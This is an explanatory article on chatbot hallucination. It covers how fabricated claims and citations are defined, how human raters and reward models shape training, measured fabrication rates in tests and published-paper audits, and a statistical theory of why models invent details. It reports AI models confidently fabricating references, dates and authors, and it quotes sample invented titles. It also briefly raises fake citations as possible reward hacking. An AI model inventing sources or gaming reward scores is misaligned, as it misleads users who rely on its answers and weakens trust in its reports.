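# Unsupported claims and invented names in chatbot answers: what the guidance requires, why models fabricate, and how raters check

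## What counts as an unsupported claim or a fabricated detail?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce similar text. Most answers are fluent, but some contain statements that nothing supports, or name people, papers, court cases and products that do not exist. Researchers often call these faults hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word covers. Developers pay people, called raters here, to judge sample answers and mark them down for such faults, then train the chatbot on those judgements.

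In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, a test they report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, the lead author, is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real thesis is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001. All three titles and years are wrong, as are two of the three universities, yet each answer looks like an ordinary entry in a library catalogue.

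ChatGPT's answer is partly right. It contains three atomic claims (claims small enough to check separately), which give a title, a year and a university. The university is correct, but a rater who can only pass or fail the whole answer can't record that.

### Five cases

The dissertation can illustrate every fault that needs its own name. The examples in this table were made up as illustrations, except for the invented title, which DeepSeek produced.

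| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| A false claim | "Kalai took his doctorate at Harvard." |
| A true claim without support | A user asks for a summary of an article that gives no date for the thesis, and the summary adds that Kalai finished it in 2001. |
| A source that does not exist | "See Kalai, *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning*, Harvard, 2005." |
| A real source with wrong details | "See Kalai, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2002." |
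| A real source that does not back the claim | A correct reference to the 2001 thesis, as evidence that chatbots invent references. |

One answer can contain several of these faults. A false claim doesn't match the facts. An unsupported claim lacks backing in the evidence the task allows, though it may still be true. Non-existence is a fault in the thing named, whether or not the sentence around it is true. For example, an answer might correctly state that George Harrison's first solo album came out in November 1968, then add a footnote to an article that doesn't exist. Someone who checks only the statement will find nothing wrong, but the footnote is a fabrication, meaning a named thing or detail that the model made up, with or without anything like an intention to deceive.

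Of the five, a true claim without support is the hardest to recognize as a fault. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such additions "factual hallucination" when they appear in summaries, and allows that they could even improve a summary. The argument against them is that a reader cannot tell them from false additions. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the material models had added to their summaries was wrong. That percentage should not be applied to today's far stronger models, but their readers face the same difficulty.

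Some invented sources are easier to spot than others. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) catalogues 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One is a journal article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an invented web address and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to an article. Another has four ordinary-looking authors, a specialised title about event cameras and a real conference as its venue. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how citations of the second kind come to look genuine. Each field looks right on its own, but the combination matches no publication. Surnames from the right field are recombined into author lists that match no paper, respected venues appear beside titles they never published, and some titles closely paraphrase real ones.

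Researchers disagree about when an incorrect reference to a real work becomes a fabricated one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because the reference then identifies a work that does not exist. Naboulsi admits that this rule is the part of the scheme most open to criticism as arbitrary. *CiteAudit* (2026), a collection of test references, is stricter and counts a wrong year as a hallucination unless the gap between a preprint and the final version explains it. A reference to Kalai's thesis with the date 2002 would therefore count as real under Naboulsi's scheme but as a hallucination under CiteAudit's. Two studies of the same answers could report different rates of fabrication without either having made a mistake.

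*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes "fabricated" from "substituted" values in the structured entries that scientists use to build reference lists. A fabricated value has no traceable origin, while a substituted value belongs to a different real paper. The distinction helps diagnose the error, because a substituted page number suggests that the system retrieved the wrong record, while a fabricated one suggests that it had no record to use.

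The third source fault is an accurate reference to a work that does not support the claim. Naboulsi calls this misgrounded and reports it separately. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, rank it as the hardest of the three to detect. A catalogue search can expose a non-existent paper, and comparing fields can expose a wrong author list, but somebody has to read the paper to see whether it supports the claim.

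### Two meanings of grounding

The requirement that claims be supported is usually called grounding, and the term has two meanings. A claim can be grounded in a text that the user supplies, as in a summary or a question about a contract. These tasks are closed-domain, which means the answer may use only what the text contains. A claim can also be grounded in the world, if a reliable source supports it.

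The same sentence can be a hallucination under one meaning and not under the other. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a biographical note that wrongly dates Kalai's thesis to 2002. A summary that says "2002" matches the note but is false, while one that says "2001" is true but contradicts the note. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that reply a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might call it correct.

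The usual rule for closed-domain tasks, as stated in *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), is that a model must adhere to the supplied context even where it conflicts with real-world facts. This makes sense for scoring summaries, but it is less clear that the person with the faulty note would want it. An answer could serve both purposes by reporting the note's date and adding separately that the thesis is from 2001.

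Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state such choices openly, and their definition includes them as parameters. An evaluator chooses a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then labels each claim $c$ in an answer to the input $x$ as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is labeled false. A claim that the document neither confirms nor contradicts may be labeled unknown, in which case it does not count as a hallucination, although it would have in the older work on summaries. To get the older result, an evaluator has to stipulate that the document is complete, so that whatever is missing from it is false.

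A rater can also check whether a source supports a statement without deciding whether the statement is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose putting "According to" and the name of the source in front of the sentence, then asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. Their example is a chatbot's statement that "he was 25 years old". The rater first has to work out from the conversation that this means George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. An encyclopedia paragraph gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It never mentions the number 25, but the statement passes because the listener can work out his age from the dates. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the reliability of the source to a separate check, so a sentence that faithfully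 repeats a bad source passes their test.

Test results also suggest that the two kinds of grounding are different skills. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scored models on staying within a supplied document and on answering factual questions from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on supplied documents (69.0% against 74.2%), a decline that a single "factuality" score would have hidden.

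Much of the literature divides these errors into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but definitions vary, so readers should check which one a paper uses. An intrinsic hallucination is usually output that contradicts the input, as when a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary moves it to Rome, an example from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025). The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed more. In work on summaries, it meant material that the source document does not contain. *HalluLens* (2025) redefines it as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and Kalai and colleagues extend it to cover contradictions of external reality. If a summary adds a correct sentence that is not in its source, that sentence is extrinsic under the first definition but may not be under the other two.

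### Fiction, placeholders and marked guesses

Invented names are acceptable when the user's request calls for them. A user who asks for a short story wants made-up people in it, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly exempt fiction when they describe what training should achieve. An imaginary professor who is acceptable in a campus novel would be a fabrication in a list of experts to contact.

Placeholders are exempt for a similar reason. Readers don't take "Dear [Name]" in a template letter or "Jane Doe" on a sample form as a claim about a real person. Smith and Doe at NeurIPS were a problem because their names appeared in a reference list, where readers assume every entry is a real work.

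A guess marked as a guess makes a weaker claim than a flat statement. Liu and colleagues insist that a checker must not treat "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true", though they add that a definite figure, such as a 70% probability, can itself be wrong. A vague answer can also claim much less than a precise one, as in Kalai and colleagues' contrast between "Sometime in autumn" and "September 30" as answers to a question about a date. "I don't know" makes no claim about the date at all. A hedge in front of an exact, invented reference ("I believe the paper is by Smith and Doe, 2021") is harder to classify, so developers have to specify in their written instructions how raters should treat it.

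### How a rater's judgement gets into a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any passage. Predicting text is a different aim from answering a question helpfully or truthfully. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that pretraining can be expected to produce some false answers even if the training text contains no errors.

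The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something that answers questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave a detailed early account of this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters, had them write answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained the base model to imitate those answers.

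Then came preference labelling. A rater saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. On the rankings for about 33,000 prompts the developers trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. For a prompt $x$ where the rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces the quantity

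$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the reward model is in effect predicting a coin toss. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, it is predicting that a rater would choose that answer about 88% of the time. Training pushes the scores apart in whichever direction the raters chose.

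The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the earlier, imitation-trained version keeps the chatbot from exploiting quirks in the scores. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the raters.

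A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the preferences of the raters who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters themselves agreed with one another in only about 73% of cases. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it can't look up whether a cited thesis exists. Unless it retains relevant facts from its own pretraining, it can score an invented title low only if raters noticed inventions of that kind and marked those answers down.

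Current training methods vary. The open models in Naboulsi's experiments were first trained to imitate example answers, then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses comparisons between answers without a separate reward model, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can verify. Some developers let another model do part of the comparing. When people do it, they read two answers about a dissertation and pick the one they judge better.

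## How often do chatbots invent names and sources?

Measured rates of invention range from about one answer in ten to nearly every answer, depending on the model, the subject and the wording of the request. Most of the evidence concerns references to scientific papers, because researchers can search a catalogue to check whether a paper exists, and experts, products and events have no comparable catalogue. Some researchers ask chatbots for references and look them up. Others search published papers for references they can't match to a real paper, and find far lower rates.

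### Asking a chatbot for references

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The models wrote 84 short papers of the kind American first-year students write, and Walters and Wilder searched for all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Many later tests used a similar method.

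Two years later the rate for a newer model was about the same. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders, each with at least 20 references. They don't state whether the model could search the web. Of the 176 references it gave, 35 (19.9%) matched no work that the team could find. Another 64 pointed to real works but had errors in the entry, most often in the DOI. In total, 99 references (56%) were faulty, so "more than half" is a fair description of the faulty references but not of the invented ones. The abstract gives the faulty share as "nearly two-thirds", which fits only the discussion section, where the number of real references with errors (64) is swapped with the number without (77).

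The share of invented sources was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. In the review of digital treatments for binge eating, 11 of 24 sources were invented. The team ran each request only once, so these figures could easily change on a second run.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models on the same requests. The models were chosen partly because they could answer without retrieving documents, and they produced 69,557 references across four fields. Naser could not match 11.4% of GPT-5-mini's references to a real work, the lowest rate of the ten models. The highest rate was 56.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a rate of 48.8%, so newer models weren't always better.

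These rates are probably too high, although Naser calls them conservative. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted it as real only if it scored 80 or above. In a spot check, another model with web search found that 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of 75 with lower scores.

All ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" papers than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser gives rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are well above the overall rate of 41.7% calculated from the model totals, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

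Naser also asked questions on the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. That seems right for formal references in this test, but an answer with no reference list can still name an expert who doesn't exist, and the software that scanned the answers looked only for citations.

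### Twenty-six models and one missing reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full, with an identifier. They ran the models without web search in April and July 2026, then searched four indexes for every title the models gave. If a title was at least 90% similar to a real one, a person checked whether the two were the same paper, so a misspelt title could still count as real. A title with no match in any index counted as fabricated.

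Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. Another 30.9% gave a real title and an identifier that led to the paper, while 12.0% gave a real title but no identifier that led to it. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to give a reference.

The 55.4% figure combines results from models of very different ability. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of the time, while the five models released in 2026 averaged 35.3%. The newest came out in May, so the figures don't cover later models.

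The choice of passages also matters because in 50 of the 69, the removed reference was itself a fabrication that Topaz's team had found in print. Those passages had no original paper to recover, and perhaps no real paper fitted them. Standardizing the mix of passages reportedly made little difference, but the adjustment used the same mix of 50 and 19, so it can't show what the rate would be on ordinary passages. The models seldom repeated the old fabrications and mostly made up new ones.

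Both tests included Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In Naser's test, which allowed any papers on a broad topic, 50.6% of its references matched real works. In the 26-model test, only 2.2% of its responses gave a real paper with a working identifier. Part of the gap comes from the requirement for a working identifier, and part presumably comes from the task, because naming a well-known paper on climate science is easier than finding the one that belongs at a particular point in a cardiology article.

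Even when the models found a real paper, they often got its authors wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%. Opus 4.6 also had the highest rate of references correct in every field, at 54.6% of responses, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 48.1%. Anyone who checks only the title, first author, journal and year will miss most of these invented co-authors. The 55.4% figure also excludes these errors, though some of the references might count as fabricated under Naboulsi's stricter rule about authors.

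### Counting the answers a model declines to give

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%, but it also declined 52.1% of the requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable details. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated, which is the relevant rate for someone who already has a reference from it. Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of requests and fabricated 13.0% of the time. Opus 4.8 therefore fabricated less often than Sonnet 4.5 across all requests, but more often across the requests each model answered.

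An accuracy score alone doesn't separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. The 23.6% of FACTS questions that Gemini 3 Pro didn't get right from memory, for example, could be either or a mixture. The difference matters because a user may cite an invented paper, while an "I don't know" only wastes some of their time.

Most of the 26 models in the test hardly ever declined, but the wording of a request can change that. In experiments on open models, Naboulsi compared a neutral prompt with one that allowed the model to abstain and one that cued it to cite sources.

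| Subject | Neutral prompt | Abstaining allowed | Cue to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 38.7% | 11.3% | 48.4% |
| Medical | 43.5% | 14.5% | 54.5% |
| Legal | 17.9% | 7.7% | 53.7% |

The percentages are fabrication rates, pooled over models before and after post-training. The legal figure under the neutral prompt is low partly because Naboulsi didn't count a citation as fabricated if nobody could confirm it as real or fake, and legal citations are harder to look up than academic or medical ones. Fabrication rates fell when the prompt allowed abstention, even for questions that had no answer, where declining was the correct response.

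### "Half of medical answers"

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, in a test published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts rated the answers and judged 49.6% problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). That figure is a rate of poor advice, though it is easy to mistake for a rate of invented references.

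The team also asked the chatbots for references and called them "frequently incomplete or fabricated", according to LBC's *AI chatbots often 'hallucinate' and give inaccurate medical information, study says*. They noted that chatbots don't consult real-time data by default.

Neither finding transfers well to a current chatbot. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, released in November 2022, and Grok 2 among the versions tested. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers also wrote questions intended to push the models towards misinformation. Such questions are a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but they don't measure how often chatbots err on the questions people ordinarily ask.

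### Invented references in published papers

Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, also led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive, and dated from January 2023 to February 2026. The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. That is about one reference in 24,000.

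The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in no database, and as an error if it appeared but carried the wrong identifier. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so roughly nine in ten of the references it flagged were fabricated. The team also used AI to set aside references that looked wrong only because someone had abbreviated the title, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports. Practical Neurology notes as a limitation that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught.

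The audit may have missed a large share of invented references. It covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 23% of the total, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could count an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier or a number that belonged to no paper.

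The same group later examined 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing, and published the results in *PNAS* in October 2026. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) gives the university's account. The system checked 21.6 million references that had a DOI and flagged 1,135, in 619 papers, because no database contained the cited title. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. If that share holds for the rest, about 970 of the flagged references are fabricated.

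Both audits show a steep rise in the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference.

| Period | Biomedical papers (*Lancet*) | Science and engineering papers (*PNAS*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

Neither audit can show that chatbots are responsible, because paper mills, which sell ready-made articles, and deliberate misconduct also produce fake references. But the timing fits the spread of chatbots, and the sharpest increase in the *Lancet* audit began in mid-2024.

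Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a much larger estimate with a different method. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they searched for the titles of 111 million references cited in 2.5 million papers. The papers dated from 2020 to 2025 and came from PubMed Central and three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN). Real references can also fail to match, for reasons such as garbled text or an obscure journal. The researchers therefore treated the rate of unmatched titles before chatbots became common as the normal level of error and counted only the excess above it, without labeling any single reference as invented.

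By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to December, there were an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. The 111 million figure covers nearly six years, so it is the wrong denominator for this estimate.

The 0.27% rate for PubMed Central is about one reference in 370, compared with one in 24,000 in the *Lancet* audit of the same archive. Growth over time explains little of the difference, since the *Lancet* rate in early 2026 was only about three times its average for the whole period. More of it probably comes from which references each study checked. Zhao and colleagues looked up titles with or without an identifier, so they could count invented references that the *Lancet* audit excluded.

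Their method can also overcount, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would show up as hallucination. In support of their reading, they found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI, and the two were moderately correlated (0.44) across arXiv's subfields. The method can also miss invented references that other authors had already copied, because they accepted a title found in no catalogue as real if several papers cited it.

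The audits also differ on how the inventions are spread. Zhao and colleagues argue that they aren't concentrated in a few papers, because most of the growth came from papers in which only a small share of the references failed to match. In the *PNAS* audit, most affected papers had one or two fabrications, but 27 papers with five or more held over a third of the total. An editor who looks only for papers with many fabrications would miss the other 592 affected papers.

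### When the chatbot can search the web

A chatbot that looks up sources before answering should invent fewer of them, since it can copy a title from a page instead of composing one. Topaz and colleagues make this argument but did not test it. They add that the search tool should supply each source's full record so that the model doesn't fill in the authors itself. Their rates are for models working from memory, and a chatbot with search may do much better.

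Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise in invented references in published papers began about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT and continued to the end of their data. They suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed by automating the collection of references. The number of invented references can grow even while the rate per answer falls, if enough more people use the tools, so the rise doesn't show that search fails.

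A chatbot with search can still cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than inventing a source and harder to detect, though they give no rate for it. The 26-model test didn't measure it either. Topaz and colleagues checked whether a paper existed and its details were right, but not whether it was relevant to the passage. A model could therefore get full marks for an accurate reference to an irrelevant paper, so the 54.6% for Opus 4.6 is best read as an upper limit on its share of useful references.

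The FACTS scores on supplied documents showed that models don't always stick to the right text even when they have it. This suggests that a genuine link at the end of a sentence is weak evidence for what the sentence says, although the scores don't measure how often citations support claims, because the models didn't have to find a source.

### From a chatbot's answer to a printed page

The tests found rates of tens of percent and the audits found fractions of one percent, but neither rate can be converted into the other. The tests measure what a model produces when someone insists on references with complete details, often on a narrow subject. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that rates in ordinary use may differ. The audits count the invented references that remain after authors, editors and reviewers have had a chance to remove them, then divide by all references, including the many that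 people found themselves.

The audit's 0.39% rate of invented references on arXiv doesn't show how often authors take references from chatbots or how carefully they check them. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots invent 40% of the references they supply. If authors check nothing, chatbots would need to supply only about 1% of references to produce that rate. If authors catch nine inventions out of ten, chatbots would need to supply about 10%.

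Later checks remove some invented references. Topaz's group found fabricated references in 37.2 of every 10,000 papers on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, compared with 16.4 of every 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't routinely audit reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

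Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake citation. The citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

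## Why do language models invent specific details?

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are valid dates, but they are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. An explanation has to cover both why the model gave a date at all and why the date changed each time.

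The researchers trace invented details to pretraining. Later training teaches a chatbot to decline some questions, but that seems to work less well when a question contains a familiar name. Experiments on the models' internal workings suggest why.

### Producing statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program labels statements as valid or as errors. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. It labels a statement valid if the statement's probability is above a fixed cutoff, and an error otherwise.

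A model that does badly on this test must also make errors when it writes. The bound appears in the 2025 paper and again in the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026):

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

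- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are their sizes.
- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model labels wrongly when the cutoff is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements whose probability under the model is above the cutoff. $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates a statement from this group and how often the training distribution does.

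The factor of 2 arises because the test is half errors and half valid statements. Suppose an error has a probability above the cutoff, so the model labels it valid. All errors are equally likely to appear in the test, so this one adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the misclassification rate. But the model also writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which adds more than twice as much to the error rate. The model can also label valid statements as errors because their probability is too low. If such statements make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the test, and about 30% of a calibrated model's output must be statements below the cutoff. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid statements and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be errors.

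Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the training text, and text about such people always gives a date. There are then 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. This label is wrong only for the right date, which makes up half the test. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, and the actual error rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

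Kalai and colleagues explain that chatbots rarely misspell words but do invent dates because spelling follows patterns and birthdays don't. A model that has read enough English can tell that "Greatings" is an error even if that exact misspelling never came up, but knowing everyone else's birthday would not help it work out a particular person's.

The bound is only informative if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it so. Training lowers the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text $x$. If the statements above the cutoff made up 50% of the text but had only 40% of the model's probability, scaling up their probabilities would lower that average, so a model that has finished training should have no such gap. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, which even a model that gave every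 string the same probability would have. The researchers compare such a model to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the share of rainy days.

### Facts that appear only once

Few questions concern people who are absent from the training text. To estimate how many do, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays: six of Einstein's, two of another physicist's, and one each for two people known only from an obituary. Two of the ten examples are singletons, so the rate is 20%, although half of the four people appear only once. The researchers' summary refers to 20% of "birthday facts" appearing once, which is easy to misread as a share of people.

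The singleton rate estimates the chance that the next question concerns a fact missing from the training data, since nobody can measure that chance directly. Alan Turing devised the method. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

For arbitrary facts, Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper (Theorem 3 in *Nature*) states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

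$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - s_N.$$

Here $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $s_N = (35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ is a correction that shrinks as the number of training examples, $N$, grows. With a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, $2/K$ is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so $s_N$ is about 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. Subtracting both from the singleton rate leaves an error rate of at least about $0.18 - \delta$.

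The bound depends a good deal on the size of the dataset. It drops to about 0.08 with one million examples, and with ten thousand it falls below zero and is uninformative. With 100 million it is close to the best possible, because the theorem also gives an upper limit. In this example, a simple, calibrated program that memorizes every answer in its data and guesses about everyone else has an error rate of at most 0.201.

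The same program shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. When the program has no answer, it says "I don't know" only as often as the training text does. If the text has "I don't know" in place of a birthday one time in ten, the program still guesses the other nine times.

A trained model cannot depend on an answer that was missing from its data, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) treats that answer as if it were drawn at random after training. No matter how the model labels the possible dates for an unseen person, its expected error rate on the test for that person is then one half. The first bound doubles this half, which gives an error rate close to the share of questions about unseen facts. The singleton rate estimates that share.

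The theorem assumes that every question has one correct answer, drawn at random, which can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training data are questions and answers with the same mix of subjects that users will ask about, which the researchers call unrealistic. They expect more errors where this assumption fails or where the training text contains mistakes, but that is not part of the proof. They cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026), which they say largely corroborates the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

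### References fit the theory less well

Most of the measured fabrication concerns references, which the singleton rate explains less well. Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* version that a published work tends to appear in many places, such as the author's web page, a publication server and other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but there must be some other cause.

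They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. An extreme case of a poor model is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

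Modern models have subtler weaknesses of this kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as individual letters. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. More training text would probably not have helped V3 much, because its mistake didn't come from not knowing a rare fact.

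Frequency may still matter for references, because some details in a reference are rarer than others. A well-known paper's title recurs in hundreds of reference lists, but many mentions of it name only the first author, followed by "et al." That would fit Topaz's 26-model test, where models often gave the right title and first author but invented the co-authors. It would also fit the finding that GPT-4o invented references at a much higher rate for body dysmorphic disorder than for major depression, which has a far larger literature. Neither test measured how often the names or papers appeared in the training data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

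### Does every model have to fabricate?

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to broader claims, they describe a program that anyone could build, with a database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it doesn't know never makes an error, which is consistent with their lower bound on the error rate. The model puts all its probability on a response that the training text never gives to such questions, so $\delta$, which measures this mismatch, is 1 and the bound falls to just below zero.

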